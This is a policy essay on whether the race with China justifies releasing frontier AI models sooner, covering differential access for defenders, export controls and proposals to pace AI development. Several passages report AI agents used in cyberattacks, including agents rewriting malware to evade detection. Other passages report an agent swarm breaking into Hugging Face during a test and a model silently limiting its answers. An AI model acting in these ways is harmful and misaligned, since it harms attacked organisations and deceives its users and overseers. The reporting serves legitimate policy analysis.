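A delay in training can reduce the lead directly. If the lead is six to nine months, as Sacks estimates, each month of delay uses up 11 to 17% of it. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would use up 15 to 23% of the company's own lead, if that lead is about the same size and the company never makes up the time. These figures are rough because Sacks gave his estimate in a television remark. A year earlier, he had put the lead at only three to six months, as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*.

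Postponing general release doesn't have this effect, and it may help the developer's researchers a little. Serving a new model to millions of customers takes a lot of computing power, and a developer that waits can use some of that power for research.

The government does not have to wait for a public release either. The National Security Agency had Mythos Preview in April, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that approved government organisations were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5 at the end of June. Trump had set up the procedure for early government access only six days before Sacks said that every month counts. A public delay under that procedure need not disadvantage the state, which for a few weeks has a tool that foreign customers cannot buy.

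The procedure is voluntary, however, so it works only while developers and officials are on reasonable terms, which Anthropic and the Pentagon were not. An agency may also need time to clear a model for its own networks. But these are reasons to arrange government access early, and releasing the model to the public would solve neither problem.

Opponents of delay can reply that national capability includes more than what the government holds. Developers need revenue to pay for the next model, and a company that withholds its best product earns less. This matters to the country mainly if customers switch to Chinese models, because American developers as a group lose little when customers switch from Anthropic to OpenAI. For now American companies have a large financial advantage. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimates in a 2026 podcast that China's six leading AI companies together earn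 about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The podcast's presenter favours slowing AI down if safety requires it. Withholding one model for a few weeks, while the developer's other models stay on sale, would barely change that ratio, but an open-ended hold by every American developer might change it noticeably.

A developer also learns from its customers, who find uses its staff never tried and faults its testers missed. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 exposed one such fault, though a longer private trial might have exposed it too. Restricted release provides some of this feedback, but from a smaller and more careful group of users than the public.

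Supporters of the race argument also tend to assume that restraint explains China's progress. In *An open letter to David Sacks* (July 2026), Gary Marcus accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the cause. If he is right, less restraint would not restore the lead.

The premise that delay reduces national capability is strong for pauses in training but weak for short postponements of general release. It most needs support for its proponents' most specific complaints, which concern America's allies and the people who protect networks.

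### The military strand

Bessent's warning is mainly about military power. He said the large American defence budget would fail to protect the country if China pulled away on AI. In cyber operations, staying ahead means having better tools than China for breaking into networks and keeping intruders out. Even Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, accepts part of this argument. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thinks Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead, and he calls this a significant national security risk.

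This is a good argument against pausing training, since no army can use a model that nobody has trained. It is a much weaker argument for general release, and where attack is concerned it may even favor limiting access. An intelligence agency that plans to use a zero-day loses it once somebody else finds and patches the flaw, which is more likely when anybody can buy a model that finds flaws. Sacks told Kudlow that Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon". A government that believes this has a reason to keep such a model for its own agencies and a few trusted partners. The administration's moves against wider access in April and June suggest that it has sometimes seen broad access as the greater danger.

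Defence is harder to leave to the state alone, because private companies run many of the power grids, banks and telephone networks that an enemy would attack. The armed forces depend on these services too. Ferren gives the example of Japan, where American bases get their power, water and communications from local suppliers. Those suppliers cannot use a model that only the National Security Agency has.

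### Defenders who cannot get the model

Ferren argues that AI tools can favour defenders over attackers, but only if as many defenders as possible have them, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way". In his account, the White House responded to Mythos by trying to get American companies and agencies to repair as many flaws as they could before adversaries had similar models. He thinks refusals and restrictions waste that time.

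One of his complaints about Fable 5 is that a hospital's security team without special approval got help with cyber questions only from the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also apologised on 11 June, after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users the company suspected of trying to copy its technology. When limits are hidden, a defender who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the code is safe or the answer was limited. The Commerce Department's order followed on 12 June.

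Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied security specialists had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund. Tech Policy Press reports that Alex Stamos, a well-known security executive, organised such a letter. The signatories argued that the restrictions could slow down the people who try to fix flaws before hackers exploit them, according to Scientific American. In the same article, the legal scholar Peter Swire says that banks and other critical infrastructure should scan their own systems with the best AI available.

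Ferren compares wide access with open-source software and *bug bounties*, payments that companies offer to outsiders who find flaws in their products. Both expose weaknesses and still make software safer overall. The comparison with bug bounties supports him less than he suggests. A company that pays for a flaw normally wants to hear about it privately and have time to patch it before anyone publishes the details. Project Glasswing, which Ferren himself calls "a strong start", follows the same order, with defenders first and the public later.

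He also supports some restrictions. He wants to stop Chinese developers from copying American models and to close the loopholes that let them get advanced chips. He accepts that developers and the government will sometimes have to restrict a capability, and asks them to decide together, openly and consistently. To help defenders, he proposes public money where companies can no longer afford to subsidise access, security tests of neglected open-source projects and industrial control systems, and official benchmarks so that buyers can compare AI security tools. A developer could delay general release and still support all these measures.

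The critique is therefore strongest against delays that leave defenders with nothing, such as the June order, and against safeguards that block honest security staff. Anthropic's access tiers, opened in October, partly address the second problem, but they require each defender to apply. Small organisations may never apply, so only general release helps them, provided they have somebody who can use the model and install the patches.

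### What allies learned in June

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney reportedly told other G7 leaders that the order showed the danger of relying on American models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes the same point about any country that depends on American frontier AI, since Washington could withhold it at will. Ferren fears that allies will refuse American systems if a developer can secretly weaken them or the government can cut off access without warning. If those allies bought Chinese systems instead, the United States would lose customers and influence, and some of its allies' infrastructure would run on a rival's technology.

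Swire also argues that the United States becomes less safe when attackers damage an ally's critical infrastructure because the ally's defenders lacked the best tools. Banks and software companies on different continents use the same systems, so a break-in at one can spread to another.

Most of this evidence comes from a sudden government order that removed products people were already using. A developer that announces a staged release in advance and includes allies from the start gives them much less reason for distrust. Glasswing does include foreign members, but allied organisations outside the programme wait longer than American ones inside it and have no say in who gets in.

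### The open-model strand

Zuckerberg's version of the argument is about open weights. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August 2026, he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He wants many people to have powerful AI because he distrusts a world in which a few institutions control it. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

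Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, so if American developers keep theirs closed, people who want a model they can run and alter themselves will choose a Chinese one. Zuckerberg doesn't want Washington to ban Chinese models. "Our goal should be for American open source models to be the best globally," he wrote, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. He asked the government to remove the hurdles facing American models, which he says include worse access to training data. Reuters reports that he also rejected the idea that AI is too dangerous for wide distribution.

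There is demand for Chinese open models. They made up 41% of downloads last year on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, a larger share than American models, according to Fortune figures cited by Kumari. DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens have been experimenting with Chinese models. One measurement company found that recent models from two Chinese developers could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the price of American models. Some people who dislike Meta also support open-source AI. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right about its importance (Fortune, 2026).

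Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, has also contrasted China's open approach to AI with America's closed one and said that China will let no country dominate AI, according to NDTV Profit.

Little of this applies to the delays of 2026. Releasing Mythos Preview or Astra a few months earlier would not have given anyone an American alternative to a Chinese open model, because the weights would still have been closed. Download counts measure popularity, and a developer can be popular without publishing the model that is best at hacking. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, competes for the same users as small Chinese models, and Meta did not have to publish a frontier model to release it.

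That compromise may not last. Ferren points out that general models get better at cybersecurity as their basic reasoning improves. A future open model that is good enough to win customers from Chinese rivals may therefore also be good at hacking, and Meta would have to choose between releasing it to compete and withholding it. Zuckerberg's argument and the argument against him are both strongest in that situation, because withholding the model would leave the market to Chinese developers, but nobody can recall published weights.

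### Who profits from the argument

Critics say that the people who warn most loudly about China have money at stake. Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he was shaping AI policy, according to a New York Times count cited by 80,000 Hours. Jensen Huang, who opposes a slowdown, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that faster development requires. Meta, which has fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, would benefit from looser rules, and Nolan suggests that its return to open models may be an attempt to regain momentum and win political support.

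Sacks answers that government ethics officials approved his position. 80,000 Hours responds that the waivers came from the White House's own lawyers, a month after Trump dismissed the head of the independent ethics office. On China, Sacks told an interviewer in October 2025, "I consider myself to be a China hawk," according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

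He also returned the accusation, saying that Amodei's call for common rules smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that keep newer competitors out. He added that developers who slow down are partly protecting themselves, because they could face enormous legal claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. Both sides have commercial interests, but these can't show whether any of the four premises is true. Ferren's case for defenders, for example, doesn't depend on whether Sacks owns shares.

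The critics' better evidence concerns the consistency of Sacks and Huang, who have both pushed for fewer restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Huang also wants to sell more chips to China, where developers are short of them. He argues that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be true, but the chips also let those developers train stronger models, which shortens the American lead more directly than making customers wait a few weeks for Fable 5.

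## The case for delay: release spreads the capability

Supporters of delay argue that selling a model that can hack gives the capability to the rivals the race argument is about. A model on general release has customers all over the world, including spies and criminals using false names. Many rivals can therefore buy the capability instead of building it, so supporters of delay reject the premise that rivals will build it whatever American developers do.

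Someone can hold this view and still agree with Sacks that the lead over China matters. Suppose only an American company has a model that writes exploits within hours. While the company restricts access, American agencies and software makers can use the model, and hackers in Beijing or Moscow must work with something weaker. After a general release, those hackers can use it too unless its safeguards stop them, so the United States loses much of its advantage.

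According to Just Security, Chinese and Russian companies could not use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so they will be exposed once hackers can widely get such models, unless they buy software and services from Glasswing's partners. That probably overstates the gap, because repairs to widely used software such as Linux reach Chinese users too. The advantage also has a drawback, because fear of American attacks gives Chinese developers more reason to catch up, including by copying American models, although it gives Beijing more reason to negotiate.

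Just Security concludes that restricting release "only buys time". If a developer releases a model immediately, a rival gets its capability immediately. If the developer delays, the rival waits until the model is released or until it can get an equally capable one elsewhere, whichever comes first. A six-month delay therefore sets a gang back six months if it would otherwise need a year to get an equal model, and four months if it could download one in four. It doesn't set back a state that already has one.

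### Who gains from a release

China has its own frontier developers, so its state hackers can expect to get a Chinese model with these abilities eventually. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no developer that competes at the frontier, so they depend largely on what others build, as criminals do. An American release gives them a tool they could not have made, and they are too far behind to take the lead during an American delay.

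*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a general theory of who gains when researchers publish something dangerous. An attacker's gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone is wider when few experts could make the discovery, and wider still when using it takes little skill. A frontier model sold as a service meets both conditions, since very few organisations can build one and almost anybody can type a request into it. China's best developers are near the upper edge of the zone, while Russian spies and criminal gangs are well inside it.

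In this theory, publication also helps defenders if they lacked the knowledge, can use it, and can turn it into a repair that is easy to make and spreads quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe think software often meets these conditions, because a patch may take only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can install automatically over the internet. They expected AI research to meet them less often. Much AI misuse exploits habits that no patch can fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

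A model that hacks attacks software, so the theory supports delay less than it first appears to. But even researchers who disclose software flaws customarily give the software's maker time to patch first, whereas a criminal who finds a flaw with a newly released model warns nobody. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two people who copied GPT-2 in 2019, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw, and he criticised OpenAI for waiting several. The comparison supports a delay of weeks rather than many months.

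Shevlane and Dafoe were also writing about published research, which nobody can withdraw. A company that sells access to a model can at least close accounts, so their theory fits the release of open weights better than general release as a service.

### Attacks with released American models

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about thirty organisations, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. The group used fairly unsophisticated hacking tools and a model that came with Claude Code, a product on general sale.

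A state with its own frontier AI developers chose an American product for the campaign, which supports the view that releasing a model transfers its capabilities to rivals. The campaign is weaker evidence of how much damage that transfer does, because few of the attacks succeeded, the account comes from Anthropic, the product's developer, and nobody knows how well the group would have done with another model.

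By the following September Anthropic had many more cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Every class of attacker it investigated had by then adopted the method of the 2025 campaign, in which people choose the targets and AI agents do much of the work. The cases include:

- A Russian-speaking group, whose methods match those of state espionage, targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer did.
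- Criminals linked to the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its client organisations. AI agents did nearly all the work.
- A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media companies, and got inside at least 14 of them.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated searches of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The break-ins that its members carried out by hand, however, were all against victims in China.

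Of all attackers, Russian spies and criminals should gain the most from other people's models, and in these cases they were using one. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. It has also studied a broader sample, the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them had used AI to build attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Both sets of cases leave out attackers Anthropic did not notice, and neither can show how much of the harm would have happened without Claude.

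All the hackers in the September cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of Fable or Mythos models, which may mean that its safeguards and restrictions work. But Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the nine months, and the most careful attackers may have gone undetected. The cases show that attackers will use a capable model once it is on sale. It is reasonable to infer that they would do more damage with a stronger one, but the cases don't show this.

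Some criminals also want models they cannot buy. One Russian-speaking attacker stole an AI vendor's access keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, seeking a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. But restriction does not always work, and a group had already gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor.

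General release also makes it easier to steal access to a model. An *API key* is the code that lets a customer's software use a model, and customers often leave their keys exposed in apps and public code. A thief who finds one can use the model at the customer's expense, and to the developer this looks like the customer's own activity. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. A restricted release leaves far fewer keys to steal, though each is worth more.

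### Attacks with a Chinese model

The best recent evidence against delay comes from *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published by the security company CrowdStrike on 29 October. It describes a Chinese-linked group that ran its AI agents mostly on a model from DeepSeek. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within eleven days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

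The agents worked through ARTEX, an open-source program that divides an intrusion into tasks and passes them to several agents at once. A person gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. In The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a hacker typing by hand issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

CrowdStrike learned this from files that the attackers' server intermittently exposed, including transcripts of the agents' work (Bot Mutiny, *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek*, 2026). The files are unusually direct evidence of how an attack worked, but the number of victims is less certain. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) puts it at 140, which includes break-ins that CrowdStrike infers with moderate confidence. CrowdStrike's own report confirms activity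 inside only nine organisations. CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a government or a victim, and it sells protection against such attacks.

If DeepSeek's model was enough to run this campaign, no American decision about release could have prevented it. It probably was enough, but the group also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The techniques were familiar. Against a Greek government body, for example, the agents used keys, taken from a 2022 file, that the organisation had probably never replaced. Chinese hackers can evidently automate ordinary break-ins with mostly Chinese technology. But this campaign is poor evidence of whether they could match Mythos Preview at finding new flaws in an operating system.

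Other attackers combine Chinese and American products. Deepwatch, a security company, describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code to run commands. ARTEX can apparently also connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, and extortion gangs have used it since late August. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

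The evidence about Iran and North Korea is weaker. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that an Iranian group used a language model to write phishing messages, and that North Koreans used generative AI to invent job applicants and fake their interviews. Neither task requires a frontier model, so these cases don't show how much either country would gain from one.

| Rival | Own frontier developers? | AI used in the reported attacks | How long an American delay can help |
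|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Claude, DeepSeek, or both | Until a Chinese model is as good |
| Russia | No | Claude | Until an equal model is available elsewhere |
| Iran and North Korea | No | Generative AI for phishing and false identities | The same in principle, with little direct evidence |
| Criminals and lone hackers | No | Claude, often through stolen keys, and ARTEX | Until an equal model is available elsewhere |

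### Serving defenders first

Withholding a model from everyone would also keep it from defenders. *Differential access* is a proposal to give defenders powerful tools before attackers can get them. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, coined the term in 2025, according to their article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes differential access as a risk-based strategy, in which access narrows as the capability becomes more dangerous. For low-risk tools, a developer should "promote access", for instance by subsidising defenders or even publishing weights. For riskier ones, it should "manage access", giving some users more of the model's abilities than others. For the most dangerous, it should "deny by default" and let only a few defenders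 use the model. Others can still benefit indirectly if, for example, the developer or a government uses the model to stage a mock attack on a power company and then tells the company what to fix.

Managed access resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI do now. In a typical scheme, makers of operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and vetted researchers can have it write a demonstration exploit but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets the ordinary version with safeguards. The makers of operating systems and security products come first because their repairs protect millions of people who have no access.

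To get into the upper tiers, applicants prove their identity, sign in with more than a password, and let the developer keep detailed logs of what they do. These checks take time and staff, and an independent researcher without an employer to vouch for them may struggle to pass. Organisations that pass also become attractive targets for theft. Anthropic has seen groups seek restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

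A scheme that favours capable defenders also gives the least help to the organisations most at risk. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are attractive targets, but few have staff who could use an advanced model well. In Lawfare, the IAPS researchers compare Anthropic's small group of partners with OpenAI's broader tiers and conclude that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into better defences where they are most needed. Developers also choose whom to admit without seeing the government's classified threat intelligence, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*.

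Differential access also becomes riskier the longer it lasts. While most defenders wait, a rival may develop or steal the same ability, and proponents call the resulting danger an "offensive overhang". Defenders outside the scheme also have little time to respond once details of a flaw become public. CrowdStrike (2026) found that Chinese-linked groups exploited critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours of a public demonstration. Differential access therefore supports a short delay, during which more and more defenders get access, better than it supports an open-ended one.

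### Objections to delay

Safeguards might make delay unnecessary if they reliably blocked attacks. A release would then give little hacking ability to anyone, and ordinary customers could still use the model's other abilities. No cyber misuse of Fable 5 is known, which is some evidence that safeguards can work. But the Claude models that attackers used also had safeguards, and Anthropic stopped some of the attackers only after they had done serious harm. ShinyHunters affiliates, for instance, copied more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

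Supporters of delay can answer that release should depend on safeguards. Anthropic's hold of 30 November, for example, lasts until the company's classifiers are good enough. The two sides would then disagree only about how good the classifiers have to be and who should check them.

Others object to letting private companies decide whom to protect. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power in the industry. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. General release would let small organisations use the models without applying for access, but would not close that gap, because richer organisations can pay for more computing time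 and for people to act on the results.

An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes that the US administration, rather than AI developers, decide who gets full-strength hacking tools. Qualified defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors would have verified and logged access, with emergency access after a major incident. This would address the complaint about private power much better than the complaint about exclusion, because elected officials would answer for the decision, but only to Americans, and allies would still have no say.

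Open-weight models from rivals are the hardest problem for supporters of delay. Once anyone can download an equally capable Chinese model, withholding the American one protects nobody and deprives honest customers of it. Delay is useful only while rivals' open models lag behind, as they did in the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones far less often than the best closed models on public sale.

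Developers often say that somebody else will release the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If each developer releases because it expects the others to, everybody releases, including those who would have preferred to wait. This reply is partly persuasive for the few American companies at the frontier. Once OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 generally available, for example, Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview did little to stop anyone who could get past OpenAI's safeguards. That restraint would have been more effective if both companies had followed a common rule. But DeepSeek and Moonshot AI might not follow such a rule even if the American companies wanted it to cover the whole field.

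Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers. Even after Chinese state hackers have a model of their own, Russian spies and criminals may not have one. An American delay can still keep the capability from everyone else as long as Chinese developers keep their best hacking models closed and well guarded, but the delay stops working once those developers publish the weights.

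## The case for building a lead first and using it to slow down

Delaying a release protects people only while rivals lack an equally capable model. Some supporters of caution therefore also want democracies to widen their AI lead over China, mainly by denying it advanced chips, and to use part of that lead to work more slowly and safely. The best-known advocate of this approach is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

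The size of the lead matters to them because it determines how much developers can slow down, and for how long, before rivals catch up. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and choose to work at three quarters of their full speed. If the Chinese developers continue at full speed, the American lead shrinks by three months a year and is gone after three years. With a lead of eighteen months, the Americans could work at that speed for six years, or at half speed for three.

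Amodei calls this *pacing*, which means advancing AI capabilities more slowly than the developer could, so that safety work can keep up. Unlike postponing a general release, pacing directly uses up some of the developer's lead.

### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic argued for building a lead before it argued for using one to slow down. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Three months earlier, Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were in China or other restricted regions.

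The company had also pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and, Semafor reported, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because that competitor could be American, a company only a few weeks ahead of OpenAI might feel unable to pause, however far behind China was.

Anthropic's paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic thought the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying American models. Chinese models would then not match the American models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the paper's worse scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, sell cheaply around the world, and help the Chinese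 military break into American infrastructure.

Anthropic argued that a close race would make AI less safe because companies would feel more pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expected China to be easier to engage on safety if the United States had a large advantage.

The paper uses Claude Mythos Preview as an example. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. This is a good reason to care who builds a hacking model first, but it doesn't affect how soon the builder should sell it. When Anthropic published the paper, it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public, and the United States still had first use of the model.

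The paper recommended tightening chip controls, stopping the copying and exporting more American AI, but not slowing down. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, which in four years went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He wanted the government to make developers test their models for risks including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

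Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow development itself, because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test in July. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

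He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

His plan has three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
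2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so this needs a waiver, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

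Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. He agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that this would be a grave danger, because China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" while democracies slow down.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in his November essay that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That is less than the year or two he hopes to gain, so either the lead has to grow to about the size Anthropic described in May, or China has to slow down as well.

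### What Amodei wants Congress to require

A company has even less room to slow down alone, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its six-week training delay. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and that both it and OpenAI say they mean to slow their work without stopping it.

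Amodei therefore thinks regulating every American frontier company would work best, since it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. *Part 2* of his essay, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law. The table follows the summary in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), and its last column shows what each rule would hold back.

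| Principle | What the law would require | What it could slow |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessing an advanced model before training it or using it internally | Training and internal use |
| Testing and auditing | Independent safety tests, with a government power to block unsafe models | Release, if a model fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for outside evaluators similar to an employee's | Nothing directly |
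| Speed limit | Possibly a 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model helps develop its successors | Internal use |
| Pacing the frontier | Meeting safety thresholds before advancing capabilities further | Development |

Amodei wants the speed limit to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He doesn't think today's models can do this, but says models may be able to soon. A qualified government agency could extend the waiting period, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If all research stopped for 60 to 90 days, the wait would use up between a sixth and a half of a lead of six to twelve months. The actual loss should be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model, but it would recur with every new one.

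According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei says the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three chip bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He also wants to leave states free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas and to keep AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the rules would bind a company determined to evade them. He also thinks that developers have not given their embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that costly rules favour established companies, and reports that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with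 that much to lose has a reason to avoid offending its client. This supports Amodei's view that companies shouldn't regulate themselves, and suggests that somebody other than the developer should choose the evaluators.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have called for a law, though the White House may resist it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei, with a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

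### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Amodei expresses his limit in months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks this is the wrong measure. Writing for Forethought, a research organisation, he argues that America's main advantage is its computing power, or *compute*. He uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that developers spend on it, while they continue to sell and use AI. He assumes that pacing makes AI safer and asks only what the US would lose by it.

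Parrack estimates that the United States has about 9 times as much compute as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a ratio of 10, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives about 16. No single company has all of that advantage, and Parrack estimates that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

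More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but research doesn't speed up in proportion because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack therefore thinks that a company with 3.5 times another's compute would do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. This fits a rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.87.

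On these assumptions, the American developer could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of its compute, even if the Chinese company used all of its own compute for research. If the American developer used 57% for research, twice as much compute as the Chinese company has, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and have 43% left for safety and security. Parrack suggests a split of this kind, which would let the lead grow while the American company worked below full speed.

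The 29% figure would hold even if the square-root rule were wrong, because two equally efficient companies with the same compute should progress at the same speed. But it assumes that the companies work independently, when in fact Chinese developers learn from American models and research. They can therefore progress faster than their own compute would allow, so an American company that only matched their compute would probably lose some of its lead.

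Parrack also thinks pacing may slow developers less than people expect. By October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. This is plausible, but one company's bad year isn't enough evidence to tell how many of its setbacks came from haste. He adds that developers need time to protect their models from spies, because a lead is worth little if China can quickly steal it.

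Even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies of its own, in the economy and in the armed forces. Parrack calls nine a minimum. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount in total, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. If three American companies each matched China's entire research effort, the ratio would be 15.

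Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. The first is that China might pool its compute in one project while American companies, as competitors, could not. If the Chinese company in his comparison has a third of its country's compute, pooling would cut the American developer's advantage from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. The national ratio would still be 9 to 1, but American companies would have to pool their compute too to benefit from it, probably with an antitrust waiver. Pooling would also have a drawback for China, because its companies would have to give up chips they use to serve customers.

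Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. If China's compute doubled, both of Parrack's ratios would halve. The government could still lift a cap on research if it noticed in time that China's supply was growing, because the cap wouldn't destroy any chips. A sudden increase would probably have to come from foreign chips, since Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate cited by Anthropic.

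Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, so officials might not know how much of the lead they had used up. Mowshowitz is less worried, because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. Parrack's calculation also suggests that the United States would keep some advantage, since it would still have far more AI at work even if Chinese models were equally capable.

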